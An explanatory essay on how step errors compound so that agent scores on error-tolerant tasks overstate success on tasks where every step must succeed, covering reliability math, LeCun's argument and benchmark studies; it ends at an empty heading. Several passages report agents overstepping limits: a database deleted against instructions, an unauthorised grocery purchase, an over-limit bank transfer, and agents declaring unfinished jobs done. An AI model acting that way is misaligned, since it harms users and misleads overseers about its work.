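# Why AI capability on error-tolerant tasks overstates capability on tasks where every step must succeed

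## Tolerant and zero-failure tasks, and what a score on each measures

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Agents make mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends on the task. A research summary with one wrong date is still useful, but a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number has failed. An agent can therefore score well on tasks that allow mistakes and still seldom complete tasks that don't.

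A small calculation shows how wide the difference can be. Suppose a task has 20 required steps and the agent has a step accuracy of 95%, which means that it gets any one required step right with probability 0.95. Suppose also that its errors are independent of one another and that it repairs none of them. On average it makes one error per attempt. Its result then depends on the rule for counting the task as done:

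| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Credit for each correct step | 95% average score |
| At least 16 of the 20 steps correct | passes 99.7% of the time |
| At least 18 correct | passes 92% of the time |
| At least 19 correct | passes 74% of the time |
| All 20 correct | passes 36% of the time |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. The last figure is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, and allowing a single error roughly doubles it. But an allowance only helps if it covers the number of errors the agent usually makes. At 70% step accuracy, the agent averages six errors per attempt. It still earns 70% under the first rule, but it gets at least 16 of the 20 steps right in only 24% of attempts, and all 20 in fewer than one in a thousand.

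### What the scores count

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each one. The main result is usually a success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. If the grader marks each task pass or fail, the success rate measures end-to-end success. Many benchmarks also award partial credit for the share of an unfinished task that the agent completed.

*AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a testing platform for agents, uses a typical formula for partial credit. Half the score comes from the fraction of steps completed and half from the fraction of data fields left in the correct state. An agent that completes 9 of 10 steps and gets 4 of 5 fields right has failed the task but scores 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. The score is useful to developers because it distinguishes a near miss from an immediate failure. But if the tenth step was to send a customer's payment, the customer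 may be no better off than if the agent had scored zero.

Graders can apply both kinds of score to the same runs. On 140 tasks that span several Mac applications, *MacAgentBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 48.6% on a single attempt and earned 64.1% with partial credit. The benchmark gives some credit for leaving existing files undamaged, so even a model that completed no tasks received a small score. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, an open-source agent earned partial scores from 0.03 to 0.28 in task categories where it never succeeded in three attempts. In the simulated workplace of *AutoBuddy* (2026), agents took up 2,483 tasks without earning full credit, and they earned partial credit on 1,351 of them.

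A pass-or-fail test is not necessarily strict, because its grader may not check for every error. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected errors that agents had made in simulated software environments and had other agents continue from just after each error. In one environment, a set of personal apps, 84 of the continued runs passed the task's own test. The original error remained in 40 of those 84 runs, and in some of the 40 the damage included a duplicate payment.

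The success rate also counts all failures equally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that it cannot distinguish an incomplete output or a formatting slip from deleted files or an unauthorised action. In one of the paper's examples from ordinary use, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions against such changes. In another, some months earlier, a newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought groceries for $31.43 without permission.

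### Four properties that decide how tolerant a task is

A tolerant task still counts as done, wholly or in part, when some steps go wrong. A zero-failure task, also called brittle, fails if any required step fails and nobody repairs it in time. Both terms describe the task rather than how it is scored. A grader can give partial credit on a zero-failure task, so a payment run that paid the wrong person can still get a decent score.

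Where a task falls between the two depends on how many errors it allows, whether anyone can notice an error in time, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the agent can try the whole task again. Everyday cases show that these vary separately:

| Case | Errors allowed | Noticed in time? | Undone? | Tried again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft report | Many small ones | Usually, by a reader | Yes, by editing | Yes |
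| Payment to the wrong account | None in the account number | Sometimes, often after the money has gone | Only if the recipient or the bank returns it | Yes, with more money |
| Parachute packed once, for one jump | Untidy folds, but nothing that stops it opening | Only by inspection before the jump | Only before the jump | No |
| PIN at a cash machine | None | At once | Nothing to undo | Usually twice |

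A mistyped PIN and a badly packed parachute both make the attempt fail, but a cash machine rejects the wrong PIN immediately and lets the user try again. A wrong figure in a report takes seconds to correct but can go unnoticed for years.

Even fields where the worst cases matter often allow some errors. The essay *Science is a strong-link problem* uses food safety as its example of a problem where overall quality depends on the worst items, yet American rules permit up to 10% of frozen asparagus spears to carry six or more beetle eggs. For AI agents, the number of errors matters less than which step went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts agents' runs by outcome and by whether a first mistake can be found in them. Some runs succeeded despite a mistake, while others failed without a single decisive one.

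*Noticing.* Software often gives no sign of a problem when an agent successfully carries out the wrong action. In one task that Dokme and colleagues used, an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and receives a message that the change succeeded. Retrying does not help with such errors. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, includes tasks with deliberate faults in the data. In one, a to-do list has items due on days that the calendar shows as fully booked. Repeating the query returns the same conflict, so the grader checks whether the agent notices it. No model passed that task in any trial.

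Whether a mistake can be undone often depends on how far its effects have spread. The recovery tool in *AgentRewind* (2026) can restore every file in an agent's workspace to an earlier state, but it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. Dokme and colleagues checked 129 errors before testing any agent on them. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 could not be fixed, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. They also followed a subset of runs state by state. In nine cases they could identify exactly when the error became unfixable, and each time it was at the erroneous action itself. Fourteen other errors in that subset were still fixable when the run ended.

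Fixable errors also differ in how much work they take to fix. *AgentHorizon* (2026) sorts the failures of computer-using agents by what recovery usually takes. A misread detail needs a short correction. An unrequested side effect may need substantial work or the cooperation of other people. If the agent missed the core of the request, someone has to start the task over. An agent may also fail to carry out a fix that exists. With a known fix and written guidance on how to carry it out, the best of the 12 models that Dokme and colleagues tested completed 54% of recoveries in two of their environments. Whether an error is recoverable can therefore depend on which agent has to fix it.

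Trying a task again requires returning to the starting state and replacing whatever the first attempt used up. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, drew these distinctions when they labelled their own test tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025). They recorded separately whether the agent has no way to check its answer, whether it would find it hard to return to the starting state, and whether success depends on a resource that it can use only once, such as a limited number of guesses. They also recorded whether irreversible mistakes were likely, which they defined as a more than 20% chance that a practitioner at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would permanently lower the achievable score in the first half of the work.

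Most real tasks lie between the extremes, and people can change how much error a task tolerates. In the companion essay *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a wrong variable name with an agent that runs an industrial plant unattended. The assistant gets what they call a reliability "discount" because someone reviews its output. Without the reviewer, the same wrong name may go straight into a working system. Rasmussen and Vicente studied equipment design for human operators in *Coping with human errors through system design*. They concluded that better training and interfaces would not remove human error, and that designers should also support recovery from it.

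### Products and processes

The phrase "every step must succeed" covers two different demands, one on the finished product and one on the work that leads to it.

A mathematical proof must be free of error, because one false step invalidates it. But a mathematician or an AI model can make any number of false starts before finding a valid proof. As long as someone can tell a good proof from a bad one (software can now check many proofs line by line), finding a proof is a tolerant process with a strict test at the end. In a single operation that nobody can repeat, such as a parachute jump or an irrevocable transfer, the process itself must be free of error, because each mistake takes effect when the agent makes it.

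Much work mixes tolerant and zero-failure tasks. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which every one of many tasks must succeed for the product to have its full value. The title refers to the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer also considered production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and stop spending effort on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable. A mistake on the face wasted all the earlier work, while a mistake on the canvas wasted only the canvas, which is why, in the model, the most reliable workers end up in the last stages.

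Inspecting the result may not be enough to catch a process error. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In one attempt, Google's Gemini 4 Argon read that a revised approval request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had authority for only $43,650. In another attempt, it waited for the approval before transferring the same amount, so only the order of events made the first transfer a violation.

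An agent's record on proofs is therefore good evidence that it can produce a flawless result when it can discard failed attempts, but weaker evidence of how it will do on a task that allows only one.

### How far a tolerant score carries over

The claim is that an AI's score on a task that tolerates errors is a rough upper limit on how well it would perform if every step had to succeed, and that how far below that limit it would fall depends on the task.

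For a single set of runs, the average partial-credit score cannot be lower than the rate of full completion, because a run that completes the whole task scores 1 and every other run scores zero or more. How much lower the completion rate is can vary widely. With an average of 95% on a 20-step task, an agent that makes exactly one error in every run never completes the task, while an agent that gets every step wrong in one run out of 20 and makes no errors in the rest completes it 95% of the time. The 36% in the opening example assumes that errors are independent.

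Kremer made a similar observation about workers. A worker with a quality of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product otherwise, always deliver 95% of the product's value, or do the job perfectly half the time and lose a tenth of the value otherwise. All three workers have the same expected output, but on a task that accepts only perfect work they would succeed 95%, 0% and 50% of the time, respectively.

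Across different tasks, the bound is only a guide because difficulty varies as well as error tolerance. An agent may score 40% on a very hard research problem with generous partial credit and almost never fail at a simple transfer. Working conditions also matter, since an agent that was tested alone may finish more of the same work in an office where a colleague catches its errors.

Rupawalla's results show how much the difference between average score and completion rate can vary within one benchmark. In the 25 tasks where a simulated bank employee supplies information and changes instructions, Gemini 4 Argon had an average score of 51.0% and completed 36.5% of its attempts, a difference of 14.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a lower average, 43.9%, but completed more of its attempts, 42.5%. The difference comes from attempts that earned partial credit, of which Gemini had 31 out of 200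 and Sol had three out of 200. With only 25 tasks, the comparison between the two models is statistically inconclusive. The grading also reduced the difference for every model, because failing any mandatory requirement, such as obtaining approval before a payment, set the whole score to zero.

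## How small step errors multiply into whole-task failure

The 36% completion rate in the 20-step example comes from a rule that engineers first worked out for missiles. Suppose a task has n required steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. The agent gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, because it succeeds at the second in a share p of the runs where it succeeded at the first. Each further step multiplies the result by p again, so the chance of completing all n steps without an error is p^n.

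If a machine runs only when all its parts work, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Engineers say such parts are in series, and they call the rule Lusser's law. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces it to Germany in the Second World War. The first ten V-1 missiles all exploded on the launching pad or fell short into the English Channel, although their makers had tried to use high-quality parts. The developers called in Robert Lusser as a consultant, and he worked out the rule.

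Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, showed American engineers the rule's consequences. A missile with 50 parts in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such parts works only 5% of the time. Cutting the 50-part missile's failure rate to 5%, the abort rate then generally accepted for piloted aircraft, requires parts that average 99.9% reliability. Carhart also defined reliability relative to a particular task, operating time and set of conditions. For example, the V-2 rocket worked in 75% to 80% of its combat launches but in only 32 of 68 (47%) American test firings after the war. An agent's step accuracy also depends on conditions, so a value of p measured in a tidy test environment may be wrong for an office.

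### Allowing some errors

For a task that tolerates errors, the calculation has to count the ways in which a run can go slightly wrong. Any particular run with k errors and n − k correct steps has probability (1 − p)^k × p^(n−k). There are C(n, k) such runs, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n steps go wrong. If the task allows up to m errors, the chance of success is the sum over every permitted number of errors:

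P(at most m errors) = Σ C(n, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(n−k), for k from 0 to m

When m = 0, only the first term remains, and it equals p^n. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, covers both models, but only for parts that can't be repaired.

The table applies the formula to an agent with 99% step accuracy:

| Steps in the task | No errors allowed | Up to 2 errors allowed | Up to 5% of steps may be wrong |
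|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 5% | 42% | over 99.9% |
| 700 | 0.09% | 3% | over 99.9% |

Allowing a fixed two errors per task only delays the decline in pass rate as tasks get longer. An allowance that grows with the task's length prevents the decline, because the share of wrong steps in a long run settles close to 1%, well inside the limit. A longer task can therefore be easier to pass under this growing allowance, even though it is harder to pass when every step must succeed. At 700 steps, the same agent almost always passes with the growing allowance but passes only about once in 1,100 attempts when no errors are allowed.

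Designers can also use the formula to work out how reliable each part must be to reach a target success rate. *Tables of Component Reliability for Binomial Redundancy Applications* (Bien, 1969) did this for NASA, with spacecraft radiators in mind. Meteoroids puncture some of a radiator's several hundred sealed chambers, but it still works if enough stay intact. For a 99% chance that a 100-part system works, each part needs a reliability of 99.99% if all 100 must work, 98.2% if 95 are enough and 95.1% if 90 are enough. The failure rate per part can thus be almost 500 times higher when the system can lose ten parts. With 1,000 parts, the required reliability rises to 99.999% if all must work and falls to 92% if 900 are enough.

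### How long a task an agent can finish

The rule also gives the length of task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this length H and the success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln p = ln s, so

H = ln s / ln p

For 99% step accuracy and 50% success, H = −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Other values follow in the same way:

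| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The task lengths in each row are about ten times those in the row above because the error rate is a tenth as high. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% divides the task length by 69, whatever the step accuracy.

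A model that scores well on single steps can still perform poorly on long tasks. Two models that score 95% and 99% on single-step questions look similar, but on a 100-step task that allows no errors, the weaker model succeeds 0.6% of the time and the stronger one 37%.

By the same arithmetic, a small later gain can close the gap quickly. If the stronger model improves from 99% to 99.9%, its success on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%, while its average partial credit rises by less than one point. Someone who looks only at the step score would think the model had almost stopped improving. Sinha and colleagues make this argument against the view that progress in AI is slowing. When step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length H that the model can finish with 50% success is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. The length therefore doubles each time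 step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875%, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

A near-zero completion rate is therefore poor evidence that the rate will stay near zero. But the optimistic reading holds only if developers can keep halving the error rate. If 0.1% of steps fail for a reason that better training cannot remove, such as ambiguous instructions, the agent will never reach 50% success on tasks longer than about 693 steps.

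### When steps are neither alike nor independent

Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration. They assume that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects its own errors. Real runs depart from these assumptions, sometimes in ways that help the agent.

Tasks differ in difficulty, for example. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its 100-step tasks and has 98% step accuracy on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so the rule predicts that it will complete 37% of its tasks. But it completes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. If the tasks have 700 steps instead, the prediction falls to 0.09%, but the agent still completes half of them.

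When step accuracy p varies from task to task, the average success rate on tasks of n steps is higher than p^n calculated from the average p, for any n above 1. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because p^n bends upwards when plotted against p. On such a curve, the average height of two points is greater than the height of the curve midway between them. Variation among the steps of a single task has the opposite effect. If 99 steps are certain to succeed and one is impossible, average step accuracy is 99%, but the agent never finishes.

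Errors may also cluster in certain runs, perhaps because the agent misread the instructions at the start. For two steps, the chance that both succeed is p² plus the covariance of the two outcomes, which is positive when they tend to succeed or fail together. For longer tasks, a shared cause that raises or lowers the accuracy of every step in a run has the same effect as mixed difficulty, again by Jensen's inequality. However the errors are related, the success rate for 50 steps at 99% each lies between 50%, if no run contains two errors, and 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. Independent errors give 60.5%.

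Clustered errors can also lower the score on error-tolerant tasks. If all of an agent's errors fall in a few runs that fail completely, the agent passes error-tolerant and zero-failure tasks equally often.

If an agent's failure rate rises during a task, it will succeed less often than a short test would predict. Suppose an agent has 99% accuracy for the first 50 steps and 97% for the next 50. A tester who measured only the early steps would expect it to complete 37% of 100-step tasks, but it completes 13%. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as runs went on, partly because some models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. On a task that allows no errors and no repair, however, a run has already failed by the time earlier mistakes can cause more, so the additional mistakes lower the partial score but not the completion rate. The completion rate falls only if the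 first error becomes more likely.

The chance of an error could rise without any visible mistake. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small inaccuracies build up in a language model's attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others, and cause a wrong output once they cross a threshold. Their formula predicts accuracy from the task's complexity and two fitted numbers, the noise rate and the number of plausible wrong outputs. Its predictions matched the performance of three models on various repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic, with some deviations.

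*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a sharper drop, or "accuracy cliff", on repetitive tasks. The drop typically came at lengths of 10 to 300, far below the models' limits on text length. If errors were independent, the logarithm of the success rate would fall linearly with output length. To reproduce the faster fall, the paper uses a model in which correctness at each position affects correctness at the others. The attention mechanism inspired that model, but the paper does not derive it from the mechanism. On such tasks p^n can overestimate the success rate, although it underestimates it across tasks of mixed difficulty.

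### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known use of the product rule in AI is an argument that large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most agents, cannot be made reliable over long outputs. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented the argument on a slide in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). He gives each token a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He calls such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

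If e is 1%, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. The Harvard slide does not mention independence, but PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version with the words "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself.

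Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Independence matters least, because even without it, the chance of a fully correct answer equals the product of the chances that each token is acceptable *given that the earlier ones were*. For that product to shrink exponentially, the chance of a ruinous error must stay above some fixed level as the text grows. If that chance falls fast enough, the chance of success levels off. For example, with error rates of 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the chance of an error-free run stays above 50% however long the run.

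Whether small errors ruin an answer therefore depends largely on which tokens they affect. A writer can phrase a correct explanation in thousands of ways, and an odd choice of word seldom makes it false. In some versions of the argument, each slip takes the text further from anything in the model's training data. A commenter in the forum thread *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replies that unfamiliar text can still be coherent and true.

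Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, develop the idea into a formula. They divide the n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the n − k others, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. The chance of a correct answer is then about

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest. For evidence they cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the others never fail, it is correct 40% of the time.

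What happens to longer answers depends on how fast k grows. Starting from the same 90 key tokens, the formula gives:

| Growth in the number of key tokens | 10,000-token answer correct | 100,000-token answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 0.01% | practically never |
| With the square root of length | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 30% | 22% |
| None after the first 90 | 40% | 40% |

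Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than the text, as in the lower three rows. But they also describe the key share as small and stable, which would make k grow in proportion to the text. That is the top row, where the decay is slower but still exponential. Dependence on distant context is also an imperfect sign of importance, since a misplaced minus sign can ruin a calculation even if it depends only on nearby text. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the growth rates remain hypotheses.

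This reply is more convincing for long texts than for long zero-failure tasks. It leaves out tokens where an error would be harmless, but by definition an error in any required step of a zero-failure task makes the whole task fail. An agent that has to make 300 correct transfers must still get all 300 right, even if most of the words it writes along the way are unimportant.

The other main reply is that AI systems can repair their errors. Miranda proposes a model in which a system is either on track or off track, and has some chance of getting back on track at each step. The chance of being on track then settles at a fixed level instead of falling towards zero. A program that checks each step, such as a proof checker, could make this recovery possible by rejecting a bad step and having the system try again. Miranda suggests comparing this model with (1 − e)^n on measured success rates at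 different task lengths, but gives no results.

LeCun's definition is also ambiguous about errors that the model repairs. If the set of correct answers includes those in which the model makes a slip and then corrects it, the slip never takes the text outside that set and does not count towards e. The formula can still hold on this reading, despite the objection, but e becomes the rate of errors that the model fails to repair, which may be far lower than the rate of all the errors it makes.

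### Long runs in 2026

Measured success rates limit how large e can be. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps of simple addition with at least 80% accuracy. Under the product rule, this means it made an unrepaired error at most about once in 9,750 steps. The agents of 2026 work on messier tasks. In Rupawalla's simulated banks, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol had a 42.5% completion rate. If an attempt there takes 10,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, that rate implies one ruinous error in about 11,700 tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of a ruinous error, the agent would almost never finish.

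A single success on a long task proves little, so the success rate matters. By the product rule, an agent with 99% step accuracy completes a 700-step task only about once in 1,100 attempts, but a developer who runs thousands of attempts will probably get at least one success to publicise.

The trend over time is harder to reconcile with LeCun's claim that the problem cannot be fixed. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the length of task that leading models complete at a fixed success rate has grown roughly exponentially across recent generations. If human working time is a fair stand-in for the number of steps, the horizon formula implies that the rate of unrepaired errors has halved with each doubling of length. Developers achieved this with models that still generate text token by token. They also added a good deal to that process,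 including longer reasoning, tools and checks. Someone could call the result a redesign, but the prediction that long outputs must fail because they are autoregressive has turned out to be wrong.

LeCun's more recent case against language models does not rely on the exponential formula. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LeCun argued that they are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. LeCun thinks that requires systems that learn how the physical world works.

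Agents still fail at long tasks often enough for the product rule to be a useful warning. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from the goal. They also find that the software that runs a model's tools and handles retries often limits task length more than the model does, so the same model can have different effective error rates in different products. They list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

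## What happens to accuracy during a long run

The product rule assumes that an agent is as likely to get the last step right as the first. In a real run, the first error may become more likely as the run goes on, and the agent may do worse after making it. If the agent can't repair errors, its chance of completing a zero-failure task depends only on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. On a tolerant task, accuracy after the first error also matters because it determines how much of the remaining work is usable.

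### Planting errors in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and had them answer without reasoning first.

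All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% step accuracy, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly, even to a total that is already wrong, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns cannot explain the drop. The remaining explanations were the growing length of the text and the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with a fully correct record, so length alone does some harm. It fell further as the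 share of wrong answers rose, which they call the self-conditioning effect.

Larger models lose less accuracy over long runs, but their size does not protect them from the effect of planted errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in the record were all correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a record of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

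*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that changing the correctness of the earlier part of a long written answer changed the accuracy of what followed. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, even when the share of correct earlier items stayed the same.

It is harder to say how often this happens to working agents. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs for agents that had repeated a mistake until the run was lost. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on a test of general assistants, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These are judgements about messy runs in which nobody planted the errors, so they show that the pattern occurs but not what caused it.

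### What reasoning first changes

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer, the effect disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The models' written reasoning did not refer to those answers. Training that rewards correct results may also have made the models less likely to continue a pattern.

Telling a model to check its earlier totals worked less well. The Gemma 3 models improved at first but then collapsed sooner, because the checks used up their context windows. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting old turns from the record did help, but this task requires only the latest total.

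The protection is weaker when the earlier mistakes concern the problem that the model is still trying to solve. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The table shows accuracy on the harder problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition:

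| Model | 2024, no wrong solution | 2024, one wrong solution | 2025, no wrong solution | 2025, one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 94% | 90% |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that ignored its earlier mistakes when adding numbers, but it lost 24 points on both sets of these problems. Most models still showed the effect when told outright that the solution was wrong. The two strongest models lost little. Each set has only 10 to 13 problems, though the researchers ran each problem 16 times.

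An agent debugging a program is closer to the second situation than the first, since it has to work with its own failed attempts. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also reports that mistakes from earlier turns can lead models away from answers they were initially confident in. Its tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The chance of a first error

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) directly measured whether the first error becomes more likely as a run goes on. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, worked through 20 ledgers of 400 records each. For every record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before.

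Accuracy got much worse on only one of the three parts, recognising repeated codes. Seven of the 20 runs contained a mistake of that kind by step 200, and 12 of the other 13 had one in the next 200 steps. At the earlier rate, only four or five of them would have. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the error rate on the sums stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step, with no clear rise.

But late steps were also harder than early ones. A code could reappear after a gap of 150 or 300 steps only once the run was that long, and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. So a test of the first 200 steps would have overestimated performance on the whole ledger. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, though, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early on.

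*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) covers more models, all fairly old: six open ones, from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, plus GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Over 10,664 runs, the models kept account balances, tracked a variable, edited a string of characters or used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. In the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of the run to 0.44 in the last.

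That fall may partly reflect earlier errors. One wrong entry makes every later balance wrong, even if the agent handles all the later entries properly. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making its first error at each of 30 steps and never repairs one. The share of runs still free of errors then averages 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over the last ten, even though the chance of a first error stays the same throughout.

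The hidden-chain task gives a cleaner test, because Mittal scored it only on reaching the end and every step is the same kind of look-up. If step accuracy is constant, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. The last column applies that rule to the 8-step result:

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps if accuracy were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
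| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The first three models did worse at 16 steps than they would have if their accuracy per step had stayed constant, two of them by a wide margin. GPT-4o-mini fell sharply earlier, between 4 and 8 steps. Mittal describes the decline as geometric, meaning that it follows the product rule, because that curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it fits poorly on this task. The percentages are all close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 runs, so small differences mean little.

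Mittal also found that shortening the record of earlier steps made success rates fall faster as runs got longer, the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues saw when they deleted old turns. Trimming removes old mistakes but also information the agent may still need.

### After the first error

According to Mittal, the first error tends to come about a third of the way through a run, and agents rarely recover from it. Other researchers have put figures on recovery, and these vary a good deal:

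- In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B repaired 19% of its wrong steps on two tests of tool use. It corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any.
- In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never recovered to solve the task.
- In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents did better. Where a run contained more than one error, they recovered from 57% of the later ones.

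Part of the variation probably comes from whether the agent gets feedback when it makes a mistake. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past an explicit error message, sometimes by retrying until a command worked. They were much worse at remembering details when no message prompted them.

Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. In *When to Intervene?*, agents completed 60% of runs in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none.

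A step is also more likely to be wrong when the one before it was wrong. In the software tasks of *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were wrong, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an older case in which a coding agent built on GPT-4 eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Neither comparison proves that one error causes the next, because agents make many errors on difficult tasks whether or not those errors affect each other. Experiments with planted errors are therefore better evidence.

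Serval introduced one error by adding 10 to the model's running count partway through the ledger. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later addition was correct in itself, so a score for individual steps could be high even though every count after the error was wrong. When he put the true count at the start of every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

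### Longer tasks are often different tasks

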